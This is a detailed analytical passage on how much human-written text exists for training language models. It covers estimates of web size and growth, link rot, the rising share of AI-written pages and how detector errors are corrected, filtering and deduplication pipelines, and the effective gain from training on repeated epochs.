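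The estimate for books could be off by perhaps half. Google DeepMind has published the sizes of two book collections, both probably from Google's scanning project. One averaged 120,000 tokens per book, matching the blog's figures. The other had 20.5 million English books and 3.4 trillion tokens, or 167,000 per book. At that length, 180 million books would contain 30 trillion tokens. Most of those books have not been digitized. Google had scanned 40 million by 2019, and the largest pirate libraries had about 31 million, with an unknown overlap.

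PDFs are harder to count because they can contain almost anything. Most academic articles are PDFs, and some are only page images that software must convert to text. Common Crawl misses PDF content, according to Educating Silicon. Educating Silicon's total also leaves out government documents and newspaper archives. Its author did not expect these to change the result much, but did not measure them.

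### How far the methods agree

The two estimates for the public web are compatible, but both start from Common Crawl, so an error in how Common Crawl samples the web would affect both. Villalobos and colleagues estimate 510 trillion tokens of text of every quality, while the blog Educating Silicon estimates 60 to 160 trillion tokens of high-quality text. The blog's figure takes 15 trillion tokens from FineWeb, a filtered English dataset made from Common Crawl, and adds 18 trillion for other languages on the assumption that 45% of the text is English. (At an English share of 20%, the addition would be 60 trillion.) The rest is a guess about pages that Common Crawl has not saved, which the author calls "extremely crude".

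The estimate based on internet users has different inputs from the estimate for the indexed web, but it is six times as large. Villalobos and colleagues present it as an upper bound, since it also includes text that search engines cannot reach. The indexed web could be several times larger or smaller than they think and still fall below that bound, so the bound does little to confirm their estimate of its size.

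Two estimates can also agree by accident. For Facebook, the blog Educating Silicon estimates 140 trillion tokens, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate 100 trillion. The blog assumes that the average user writes 0.9 posts a day, while Villalobos and colleagues assume one post and five comments a month. At least one of these assumptions must be badly wrong, and the similar totals don't show which.

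The figure of 400 billion documents from the trial is better evidence because it does not depend on hit counts or Common Crawl, but it supports only the page count. Converting pages to tokens also requires a figure for text per page, and every estimate in the table of page counts uses the same 7,000 bytes, or 1,750 tokens.

Much of that text is probably menus, cookie notices and lists of links. Villalobos and colleagues sampled 1,000 RefinedWeb pages, from which software had already removed most such material, and found an average of about 640 tokens per page. The DMOZ pages averaged 478 words, or about 600 tokens. At 640 tokens per page, an index of 250 billion pages would contain 160 trillion tokens instead of 440 trillion, and one of 400 billion would contain about 260 trillion. These figures are rough because both samples favor better pages, which may differ in length from the rest of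 the web. Still, they suggest that well under half of the raw stock is text people wrote as content.

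## How fast human-written text grows

Nobody measures how much text people add to the web each year, so forecasters infer it from counts of things such as internet users and broken links. Villalobos and colleagues estimated growth of 0% to 10% a year this way. Several studies have since found that AI systems write or edit a third to a half of new English pages, so the growth of the web no longer shows how much people are writing.

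### Four proxies and a judgment

Villalobos and colleagues start from their 2024 stock and multiply it by (1 + g) for each later year, where g is the yearly growth in tokens. They considered four quantities when choosing g:

| Proxy | Rate per year | Connection to text |
|---|---|---|
| Total internet traffic | 24% growth in 2016 | An upper bound, since most traffic comes from people reading and watching |
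| Internet users | 2% to 4% growth | The number of possible writers |
| Text per page | 2% to 4% growth | The average page in Common Crawl had 6,100 bytes of text in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021 |
| Link rot | 2% to 16% of links lost | New pages must replace the lost ones before the web can grow |

No formula connects these figures to the final range. Villalobos and colleagues reasoned that if Google's index had stayed the same size while pages disappeared, people must have been adding new ones at a similar rate, perhaps 10% a year. They doubted that growth was any higher, because that would require the average user to write much more every year, whereas tweets per user had stayed roughly level.

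But the 10% in this argument is the rate at which people add pages, and the stock grows more slowly than that:

growth of the stock = (new text ÷ existing stock) − share lost

If the index stays the same size, its growth rate is zero, however fast people add to it. The 10% rate applies only to someone who keeps copies of the pages that go offline.

The number of internet users is also a poor guide because its growth tracks how much new text people write each year, not how fast the total stock grows. If each person writes a constant amount, 3% more users means 3% more new text this year than last, but the stock grows by all of this year's text. In Villalobos and colleagues' model of all uploaded text, about 265 trillion of the 3,100 trillion tokens come from 2024, so another year like it would add 8.5%. Subtracting losses of 2% to 16% gives a range from 6.5% growth to 7.5% shrinkage, so zero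 is not a safe lower limit for the growth of text on the live web.

The amount of text on the web depends on the length of pages as well as their number, and pages have probably continued to get longer. Among pages with at least 500 characters of text, the share with 300 words or more rose from 49% in 2019 to 54% in August 2026, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. Some of the extra length may come from AI.

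The growth rate g has little effect on the date when text runs out. Ten years of growth at 20% a year instead of 10% would make the stock 2.4 times as large, but demand for training text has been growing by that factor every year.

### Why Google's index looks flat

Estimates based on search hit counts showed no upward trend in the size of Google's index from 2006 to 2015. Villalobos and colleagues found this surprising, since the number of internet users was growing by about 1.8% a year and the number of Wikipedia pages by 2.6%. They offer three explanations.

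The first is that link rot cancels out new pages. The two can come into balance on their own. If people add 10 billion pages a year and a fifth of all pages disappear each year, the total settles at 50 billion, because at that size the web loses as many pages as it gains. After that, it grows only if people add more pages each year than the year before.

Villalobos and colleagues also suggest that Google keeps its index within a fixed range to control costs, dropping the least useful pages as better ones appear. Pandu Nayak's testimony in the antitrust case supports this. If so, the index cannot show whether the web is growing.

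Their third suggestion is that the measurements miss growth outside the West, where most new internet users live. This is plausible because the word counts behind their estimate came from English pages. But in Common Crawl, pages without any English rose only from 35.8% to 37.3% of those with enough text to analyze between 2019 and August 2026. Either the growth outside English has been modest or Common Crawl misses much of it too.

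The estimates may also simply have been too erratic to reveal a trend. Growth of 3% a year would have enlarged the index by 30% over nine years, while the estimates varied by a factor of 25. Villalobos and colleagues' lower count for 2024, about 125 billion pages, is two and a half times the highest earlier estimate. If the two were comparable, the index would have grown by nearly 8% a year since 2011. Villalobos and colleagues used different words and a different sample of pages, so this is weak evidence of growth, but the evidence that the index stayed flat is no stronger.

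### Pages that disappear

Recent measurements of link rot vary even more than the range of 2% to 16%. For Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears*, researchers tried in October 2023 to open about 90,000 Common Crawl pages from each year from 2013 to 2023. Of the pages from 2013, 38% no longer existed, which works out at a loss of 4.7% a year. About a fifth of the pages from 2021 were gone, a loss of 11% a year. These figures are cautious because the researchers counted a page as gone only if it returned one of nine error codes that leave little doubt that it no longer exists.

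*Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024) cites a much higher figure from the search marketing company Ahrefs, which found that 66% of links from 2013 were dead. It attributes the difference largely to the choice of sample. How long a page lasts also depends heavily on its type. Filecoin Foundation's *The Web Isn't Forever* reports that half of pages deep within a website disappear within 1.3 years, while half of home pages last ten years or more. *The Dawn of Today's Popular Domains* (2017) found that about 55% of a site's addresses in the archived German web lasted less than a year. For shopping sites, the figure was 73%.

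The rate at which pages disappear also depends on their age. Many disappear within a few years, and those that survive that long tend to last. If the pages from 2013 had disappeared at the rate Pew found for pages from 2021, only a third would have been left after ten years, but 62% were. A single yearly rate therefore depends on how many new pages are in the sample. Several of the studies behind the 2% to 16% range followed links cited in journals and newspapers, and those pages are probably more durable than most.

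Text can also survive after its link dies. *Lost, But Preserved* (Alam, 2025) counts a page as "rescued" if it is dead on the live web but present in an archive. *Gone but Not Forgotten* (Internet Archive, 2026) describes a study of 27.3 million addresses sampled from the Internet Archive, about 65% of which were dead when researchers checked in 2023. Anyone with access to the archive could still read whatever it had saved from those addresses.

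### Fewer people writing in public

New human text could also become scarcer if people ask chatbots their questions instead of posting them on public forums, or move their conversations into closed groups. Moving to a closed group doesn't reduce how much people write, but crawlers can't access the text.

Reddit's percentage growth was already slowing before chatbots became popular. Villalobos and colleagues found that posts and comments had grown almost linearly since 2011, increasing by a similar number each year, so the percentage growth kept falling. A curve with constant percentage growth did not fit the data on Reddit submissions.

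*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) reports a more recent sign of decline. It counted how many new addresses the Internet Archive saved from each of a set of websites that appeared in Bing search results and had been active in every year from 2020 to 2022. Sites that now consist mostly of AI-written text typically had 2.3 times as many new addresses after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as before it. For the other sites, the ratio was 0.7.

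That would be expected if human writers were publishing less, but it may exaggerate the decline. Some active sites become inactive in any period, so a group chosen for its past activity will usually look less active later. What the archive saves also affects the counts.

### How much of the new text comes from AI

Before 2022, researchers could treat nearly all new web text as human-written. They now have to estimate the human share, usually by running a sample of pages through a detector, a program that scores text for statistical signs of machine writing.

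*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages by the month in which the Internet Archive first saved them. By mid-2025, its detector classified about 35% of new pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from zero before ChatGPT. The paper tested the detector directly on only 20 human texts in each length group. A detector that wrongly flagged 10% of human texts would still get all 20 right about one time in eight. The near absence of flags before ChatGPT is better evidence that false alarms were rare.

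The highest estimate of the AI-written share comes from Graphite, a marketing agency. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 English articles with publication dates from January 2020 to March 2026. The share written mainly by AI reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Graphite averaged the results of three detectors. Its first study used only one and produced results about 3 percentage points higher. That detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles as AI-written, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

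For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 English pages, old and new, from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In the July 2026 snapshot, an AI-text detector flagged 10% of all pages and 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. According to Pew Research Center's methodology for the study, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and these pages are not a random selection.

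The main results and error rates are as follows. ("Open Pangram" is a free version of the commercial detector Pangram, and Binoculars is a free detector that works from how predictable a text is to two language models.)

| Study | Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text caught | AI share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | Pangram | None in small tests | All texts over 50 words in small tests, except those from two older models | 35% of new pages, mid-2025 |
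| Graphite | Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | 1.4% to 1.8% | 98.0% to 99.9% | 50% of new articles, early 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Open Pangram | About 1% | 96% agreement with commercial Pangram on all pages | 35% of dated pages since ChatGPT, 10% of all pages, July 2026 |
| He and Govindan | Binoculars, on 15 pages per site | 0.12% of sites | About 98% of sites made with older models | 21% of new sites, early 2026 |
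| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Open Pangram and Binoculars | 4.5% of English-only pages (Open Pangram) | About 72% in English, 36% in other languages (Open Pangram) | 24% of all pages, August 2026 |

The last study puts the AI share of English-only pages at 32.8%, against Bestvater and colleagues' 10%, although both used Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages only a month apart. Part of the gap arises because the 32.8% covers only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 58% of what Common Crawl captures. If the remaining pages contained no AI text, the share of all English pages would be about 19%. Bestvater and colleagues also didn't correct for AI text that the detector missed. If it caught 72% of AI text, their 10% would become about 13%. The rest may come from differences in cut-off score or text extraction.

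Four of the five studies use some version of Pangram, so they are not fully independent. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that a newer commercial version missed 36% of the AI texts that Open Pangram missed, but only 4% of those that Open Pangram caught. Two versions that both label a page as human-written may therefore be making the same mistake.

### Correcting for detector errors

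The share of pages that a detector flags is not the share that AI wrote. Let f be the share flagged, p the true AI share, a the false-positive rate (the share of human pages wrongly flagged) and b the detection rate (the share of AI pages caught). The flags come from both kinds of page:

f = p × b + (1 − p) × a

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (f − a) / (b − a)

Suppose a detector flags 5% of human-written pages and 90% of AI-written pages. If it flags 40% of all pages, the true AI-written share is (40 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 41%, because the AI pages it misses slightly outnumber the human pages it wrongly flags. If it flags only 10%, the true share is (10 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 6%, because nearly half of the flagged pages are human-written.

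In practice, a and b are themselves estimates. The next table shows how the answer changes if a could be anywhere from 3% to 7% and b anywhere from 80% to 95%:

| Share flagged | a = 5%, b = 90% | Only a uncertain | Only b uncertain | Both uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9% | 3.6% to 8.0% | 5.6% to 6.7% | 3.4% to 9.1% |
| 40% | 41.2% | 39.8% to 42.5% | 38.9% to 46.7% | 37.5% to 48.1% |

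When AI text is rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, a, because nearly all the pages are human. The detection rate, b, matters more as AI text becomes more common. A small error in a changes p by about (1 − p)/(b − a) times as much, and a small error in b changes it by about p/(b − a) times as much. Both effects become very large as b approaches a, because a detector that flags human and AI pages equally often provides no information. Sampling more pages makes f more precise but doesn't improve the estimates of a or b.

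*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* measures a on web pages from before 2022, when nearly every flag must be a mistake. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language, although the researchers had set it to flag 1% of human text in standard tests. Website templates seem to have triggered many of the errors. The study then calculates the AI share across ranges of possible values for a and b, which is better than using a single value for each.

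The study estimates b, the share of AI-written text that the detector catches, from collections of text known to be AI-written, and the estimate depends on which collections are used. Open Pangram appeared to catch 90% of fully AI-written English text, but only 73% after the researchers removed a collection related to the detector's training data. Using 90% would have made the estimated AI share about a fifth too low. For other languages, b is 36%, so the correction nearly triples the flagged share. That 36% comes from a single test collection of text from 2023-era models, so the study's interval for non-English pages, 15.4% to 18.4%, is probably too narrow.

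Newer models make b harder to estimate. He and Govindan's method detected about 98% of the test sites they made in 2025 with the website builder Wix. In September 2026, after Wix had overhauled its builder, the method detected none of 67 new Wix test sites. It also missed every test site made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Because the method misses such sites, He and Govindan treat their 21% as a lower bound. The commercial version of Pangram detected all the new Wix sites, but they estimate that using it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

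### What remains for human text

AI's share of new text can rise without people writing less. If AI accounts for half of new articles, people may be writing as many as before, with the total doubled, or half as many, with the total unchanged. Telling which is closer to the truth requires knowing how fast the whole web is growing.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that the AI share of pages has been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year and reached about 24% in August 2026. At that rate, the share was about 16% a year earlier, so the human share fell from about 84% to 76%. To keep the number of human pages level, the total number of pages would have had to grow by about 11% that year, which is above the top of Villalobos and colleagues' range for all text. The number of purely human pages on the live web is therefore probably falling. This rough calculation overstates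 the loss of human writing because it counts pages that a person wrote and AI edited as AI text.

The outlook is better for developers who keep old pages. Common Crawl visits about 700 million new addresses a month, which adds roughly 9% a year to its archive of about 95 billion. If AI writes a third to a half of the new pages, the archive's human text grows by about 4% to 6% a year. That rate depends partly on how many pages Common Crawl fetches, and some of the new addresses lead to old pages or copies.

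## How much of the text is good enough to train on

Developers discard most of the web text they collect and train on the best of the rest more than once. To account for this, Villalobos and colleagues assume that, after deduplication, 10% to 40% of web text is usable, and that training on it repeatedly is equivalent to having about three times as much. These assumptions reduce roughly 500 trillion raw tokens to an effective stock of about 300 trillion. Newer datasets support the 10% to 40% range, but the calculation doesn't subtract near-copies, which made up about half of the text in the best-documented of those datasets.

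### From web pages to training text

Most pipelines have the same five steps, though developers put them in different orders:

1. Text extraction: a program pulls the words out of each page's code and drops menus and scripts.
2. Language detection: a small classifier guesses the language, and most pipelines keep only English.
3. Rule-based filters: simple tests remove pages that are too short, repeat themselves or contain too many symbols.
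4. Deduplication: exact methods find identical documents, and fuzzy methods find documents that share most of their short word sequences.
5. Model-based scoring: a trained classifier gives each document a quality score, and the developer keeps those above a threshold.

Even the choice of program for extracting text from web pages affects how much usable text there is. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) ran two extraction programs over the same 13 Common Crawl snapshots and got 994 billion tokens from one and 1,380 billion from the other. The larger result also had 29% more text that a quality classifier rated highly.

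Two datasets from 2024 show how much the whole process removes. For DCLM, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, extracted the text of every Common Crawl snapshot from before 2023. For FineWeb, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 96 snapshots. The amounts left at each stage, in trillions of tokens, were:

| Stage | DCLM | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | 240 | Not reported |
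| After language detection and rules | About 31 | 36 |
| After deduplication within each snapshot | No such step | 20 |
| After further rules | No such step | 15 |
| After model-based scoring | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Same text without any near-copies | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The 31 trillion figure comes from *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), which ran DCLM's filters on a small random sample. The language filter alone left 28% of the text, and the full set of rules left 13%. DCLM's starting total is almost twice Villalobos and colleagues' figure of 130 trillion tokens for Common Crawl, because it counts a page every time the crawler saved it.

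The last row of the table is from Su et al. Li et al. and Penedo et al. searched for copies only within parts of their collections, so a page that stayed online for years could appear dozens of times. Removing near-copies shrinks FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, from 1.3 trillion tokens to about 0.2 trillion.

Penedo and colleagues deliberately kept these copies. When they removed copies across all 96 snapshots, only 4 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on them did barely better than models trained on text without deduplication. For one snapshot from 2013, they trained one model on the text that survived deduplication and another on the text that was removed. The removed text produced the better model, and the surviving text had more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages tend to stay online and get copied, so a page that appears only once in ten years of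 crawls is more likely to be junk.

FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens are a poor measure of supply because they already include a lot of repetition. Multiplying them by three to allow for repeated training would count the benefit of repetition twice.

### The newer pipelines

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the training data for Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI's successor to OLMo 2. Its developers removed copies everywhere and then deliberately repeated the best text. They started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. Language detection and rule-based filters left 38.8 billion, exact deduplication left 12.8 billion, and fuzzy deduplication left 9.8 billion. Cutting repeated passages out of the documents then removed another 14% of the text. This left 9.7 billion documents, 3.8% of the original number, with 8.1 trillion tokens. The final training mixture included 4.5 trillion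 web tokens from at most a third of those documents.

The most useful figures for testing Villalobos and colleagues' assumption are in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the first openly available model from the company Reflection. Reflection started with 245 billion saved pages from Common Crawl and other suppliers, of which 97 billion remained after exact deduplication. It then removed near-copies *before* filtering, so the report shows directly what share of deduplicated text passed the filters. These are the amounts in trillions of tokens, leaving out pages in other languages, which Reflection processed separately:

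| Type of page | Before fuzzy deduplication | After | After rules | After scoring | Share of deduplicated text kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 100.8 | 47.0 | 14.9 | 6.7 | 14% |
| Science and engineering | 6.9 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 57% |
| Code | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Mathematics | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 55% |
| Total | 111.0 | 52.7 | 19.5 | 9.7 | 18% |

The overall share is 18%, close to the middle of the 10% to 40% range. As a share of the text before fuzzy deduplication, it is only 9%.

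Earlier pipelines probably discarded some good text. Reflection calculated that the standard rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the technical web text in its final mixture, about 1.8 trillion tokens. Su and colleagues found that such rules removed 18% of the text that a classifier had rated highly, so they stopped applying the rules to highly rated pages.

Villalobos and colleagues had much less evidence when they chose their range. They cite two studies from 2023. In one, filtering left about 70% of a web dataset, and in the other, models did best when trained on half of the deduplicated text. Both shares are above the range. But ordinary filters had already cut the second study's text to a fifth of Common Crawl, so half of it was 10% of the original. Villalobos and colleagues do not say how they arrived at 40%.

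Other datasets allow a rougher check. If Common Crawl's distinct pages contain 130 trillion tokens and 45% of them are English, there are about 58 trillion English tokens. Su and colleagues' dataset has 4.4 trillion tokens of original text, or 8% of the English total, and Olmo 3's pool of web text amounts to 14%. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) filtered much more lightly and kept 24 trillion tokens, or 41%. All three shares would be higher if the 58 trillion excluded near-copies.

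### A changing definition of quality

These datasets differ so much in size because their makers defined good text differently, and Villalobos and colleagues changed their own definition between the two versions of their paper. In 2022 they defined high-quality text as a roughly even mix of web pages and curated sources, such as books and scientific papers. On that basis they estimated a stock of 10 trillion tokens, which they expected models to use up by 2024. In their summary of the 2024 paper, they attribute the fivefold increase in their estimate to accepting filtered web pages on their own.

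The whole increase came from reclassifying existing text. The fivefold figure also doesn't quite match the new calculation, since five times 10 trillion is 50 trillion, while 20% of 510 trillion is about 100 trillion.

Li and colleagues trained several classifiers, each with a different set of examples of good text, and used each one to select training data. On a set of 22 tests, models trained on the selected data scored 35.7 when the examples were Wikipedia articles and 41.0 when they were question-and-answer text, including popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Adding books, papers, Wikipedia and code to weaker web datasets raised scores, but adding them to DCLM lowered the score from 31.1 to 29.9.

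Those tests mostly measured general language ability, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their models were weaker at code and mathematics. In practice, developers treat text as high quality if it improves the scores they are watching, and those who care about code and mathematics have since brought curated sources back. Academic PDFs make up 14% of Olmo 3's training mixture. Code makes up 35% of Beam's and scientific text 24%, and both include material from outside ordinary web pages.

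Classifiers can also disagree about individual pages. Reflection assembled a small set of clearly good and clearly bad pages, chosen to be difficult for a classifier. DCLM's classifier would score a good page above a bad one 65% of the time, and FineWeb-Edu's would do so 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The rate for Reflection's own classifier was 91%. The test favors Reflection's idea of quality, but the company also trained models on text ranked by each classifier. A model trained with DCLM's ranking would have needed 35% more computation to predict general web text as well as one trained with Reflection's.

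How much text counts as good enough depends as much on the score threshold as on the classifier. FineWeb-Edu's classifier scores pages for educational value from 0 to 5. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a minimum score of 3 leaves 1.3 trillion tokens, and a minimum of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion.

### Filters and the compute budget

In a short training run, a developer should use only the best text, because every poor page takes the place of a better one. In a longer run, the best text runs out, and the developer has to choose between training on a good page for the tenth time and training on a mediocre page for the first time. If the supply of text stays the same, the quality threshold should therefore be lower for longer runs.

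*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) argues that how strictly developers should filter data depends on how much computation they have. For example, a developer with enough computation to train on six equal pools of text could use the best pool six times or the best three pools twice each. The paper's experiments, however, were on models that link images and text.

Li and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. They found that keeping the top 10% of pages worked better than keeping 15% or 20%. But those runs needed only 138 billion tokens, from a starting pool of 7.85 trillion. At DCLM's overall survival rate, that pool would yield about 125 billion tokens, nearly enough for the runs without repeating any text. A developer who wanted 15 trillion tokens would have to go through all of DCLM four times, and through its unique text about 15 times.

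Direct measurements of how the threshold changes are less consistent. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks pages by how closely they resemble benchmark questions. It finds that the best share to keep grows with training compute, C, as C^0.25 for one dataset and C^0.14 for another, so a hundred times more compute would raise the share by a factor of 3.2 or 1.9. At 10^23 operations, it estimates the best share at 30% and 10% of datasets that had already been through other filters.

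*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports similar experiments but finds no clear trend after accounting for noise, and suggests that the other paper's result depends on extrapolation. Reflection's tests did show a trend. Its researchers divided English web text into twenty equal tiers by quality. The top three tiers worked best in their smallest runs, and the top six in their largest. They kept the top nine for Beam because its training run was much longer than any of the tests.

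Small experiments can also mislead if they train a small model on the full dataset, because a short run doesn't need to repeat any data. Reflection therefore shrank each source in proportion to the length of the test run, so that data repeated as often in the test runs as in the final one.

Mohri and colleagues asked whether a developer with enough computation should filter at all. They compared a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little computation, but it beat all five filtered versions when models had at least 330 million parameters and made enough passes over the data. They also added pages with the words in random order, and in long runs the larger models mostly did better with these pages than without them.

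They repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extrapolated to DCLM's full 240 trillion. Unfiltered text might start to give better results than rule-filtered text at about 10^30 operations. That is 20 times the computation that Villalobos and colleagues expect for a model that uses the entire effective stock, so filtering should still help at that point. The extrapolation is very large, covering a factor of 24,000 in the amount of text. Unfiltered text did eventually give better results, but this doesn't mean that a junk page is as useful as a good one.

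Still, these experiments suggest that the usable share of the web depends on how much data a model is trained on. In Reflection's own tests, the 18% it kept was right for a model trained on 24 trillion tokens, but the best share would probably be higher for one trained on 300 trillion.

### Languages other than English

Villalobos and colleagues apply the same range to text in every language, but almost all their evidence for it comes from English. Filters for other languages are less well tested, and there is often far less text to filter.

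*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a pipeline for processing European Portuguese text from 71 collections in Arquivo.pt, an archive of the Portuguese web. Rule-based filters kept 43% of the documents that had extractable text. After deduplication within each collection, 176 billion tokens remained. Quality scoring and deduplication across collections then cut these to 41 billion, or 23%. Multiplying the two shares gives about 10%. Because some of the text removed in the second reduction was duplicate text, the usable share of deduplicated text was probably somewhat higher, which puts it in the lower part of Villalobos and colleagues' range.

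For many languages, the usable share hardly matters because there is so little text in total. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) combines three public collections of Somali text and gets 588 million tokens, and 14% of the documents are exact copies. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, even if all of this text were usable, it would be enough for a model with only about 29 million parameters.

Developers may not use all the available text. Reflection had 1.7 trillion unique tokens of non-English web text and trained on the equivalent of 0.71 of a pass through it, while it repeated its English text and its code. For a company that wants a good coding model in English, another trillion tokens of Portuguese or Indonesian may be less useful than training again on the same English pages, although the raw stock counts tokens in every language equally.

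### Training on the same text again

Until 2023, developers usually trained large language models for a single epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what further epochs were worth. They fitted this formula for the effective size of a repeated dataset, meaning the amount of fresh text that would produce an equally good model:

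D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repetitions after the first epoch. R* is a constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value, and their experiments put it at about 15. For 4 epochs, R is 3:

D′ = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15))] = U × (1 + 15 × 0.181) = 3.7U

For 40 epochs, R is 39:

D′ = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−39/15))] = U × (1 + 15 × 0.926) = 14.9U

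Training for four epochs is worth almost as much as training once on four times as much text, but 40 epochs are worth less than 15 times as much text. According to the formula, no amount of repetition is worth more than 16 times as much text.

The result for 4 epochs is well supported. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens once. The result for 40 epochs is doubtful. In runs with 44 epochs, the loss began to rise partway through, and the models did far worse than the formula predicted. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that their formula can't represent this rise, because in the formula an extra epoch never increases the loss.

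The harm comes from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training text instead of learning patterns that apply to new text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found the same problem with a dataset of 200 million tokens. They reduced it with much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters toward zero and so discourages memorization. For their larger models, the best value was more than 30 times the usual one. Even then, the best number of epochs was only 8 to 16.

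They gained more by ensembling, which means training several models on the same text and averaging their predictions. Each model learns somewhat different things from the text. They estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match an ensemble of larger models trained with strong weight decay. Ordinary training in this comparison already repeated the text, so this gain would add to the gain from repetition. But the estimate assumes unlimited computation and comes from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether it holds for trillions of tokens.

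Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to process each prompt. Kim and colleagues trained a single small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement. *q0* (2026) aims to reduce the compute needed for training instead. It trains a model for hundreds of epochs and uses copies saved along the way as the ensemble's members.

Another approach is to change what the model has to predict. An ordinary language model always predicts the next token, so its prediction tasks are the same in every epoch. A masked diffusion language model fills in randomly hidden tokens, so its tasks change from one epoch to the next. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses Muennighoff and colleagues' framework to compare the two types and finds that diffusion models benefit more from repeated text.

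*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) questions how much of this advantage comes from diffusion, since the ordinary models in such comparisons may have had too little weight decay. It finds that masking random tokens also helps an ordinary model that already has strong weight decay, so masking seems useful in itself, though it requires more computation.

Developers still repeat text far less than any of this research suggests they could. Beam's training averaged 1.73 epochs, with 1.5 for English web pages and 2.3 for code. Olmo 3's developers avoided repeating any source more than about 4 to 7 times, and used their mathematics web pages 4.5 times.

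Muennighoff and colleagues also found that they could replace up to half of the text with computer code without lowering scores on language tasks, and concluded that adding code could double a developer's supply before any repetition. That works for a small dataset but not for the whole stock, because the 3.6 trillion unique tokens of code in Beam's mixture can't double a supply of 100 trillion.

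### The effective stock

Villalobos and colleagues combine quality and repetition by multiplication. With rounded numbers, the calculation is:

500 trillion raw tokens × 0.2 for quality × 3 for repetition = 300 trillion

The factor of 0.2 is the geometric mean of 10% and 40%. For the gain from repetition, they start in their paper from a range of 3 to 15, which they attribute to Muennighoff and colleagues. They lower the top to 5 because a gain of 15 would take an impractical number of epochs. The range in their summary is 2 to 5. By the formula, a gain of 3 takes slightly more than three epochs and a gain of 5 takes nearly six. The middle of the paper's range is closer to 4 than to 3, which would explain why the effective stock is about 400 trillion tokens in the paper but 300 trillion in the summary.

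The published 90% interval for the effective stock is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. The next table shows the effective stock for different raw stocks, in trillions of tokens. The first and last rows use the ends of Villalobos and colleagues' interval for the indexed web. The second row uses the lower hit counts from Google's search page, and the fourth corrects for the share of pages in English.

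| Raw stock | 10% usable, gain of 2 | 20% usable, gain of 3 | 40% usable, gain of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 26 | 78 | 260 |
| 220 | 44 | 132 | 440 |
| 510 | 102 | 306 | 1,020 |
| 970 | 194 | 582 | 1,940 |
| 2,100 | 420 | 1,260 | 4,200 |

The values in the corners of the table are unlikely, because all three estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, about three-quarters of the uncertainty, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from the raw stock. A reliable count of pages would therefore narrow the interval more than better research on filters would.

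A stricter quality filter leaves less text, so developers have to repeat it more. Suppose a developer wants to train on about 300 trillion tokens. The best 20% of the web is 102 trillion tokens, and three epochs of it have an effective size of 293 trillion by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula. Six epochs of the best 10% have an effective size of 268 trillion, 9% less. If the best tenth of the web is even slightly better than the next tenth, the stricter filter produces a better model. An estimate of the usable share can therefore be off by a factor of two without much effect on how good a model developers could train, as long as they can repeat the text a few more times.

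A larger problem is that the calculation applies a share of deduplicated text to a raw stock that still contains near-copies. That stock also includes menus and other boilerplate, which extraction removes before tokens are counted. Reflection's results can help avoid both problems because they show how much usable text a given number of pages yields. Its 97 billion distinct pages produced 11.4 trillion tokens, of which 9.7 trillion were English and technical text and 1.7 trillion were in other languages. At the same rate, an index of 250 billion pages would yield about 29 trillion tokens, and a threefold gain from repetition would raise the effective stock to about 90 trillion.

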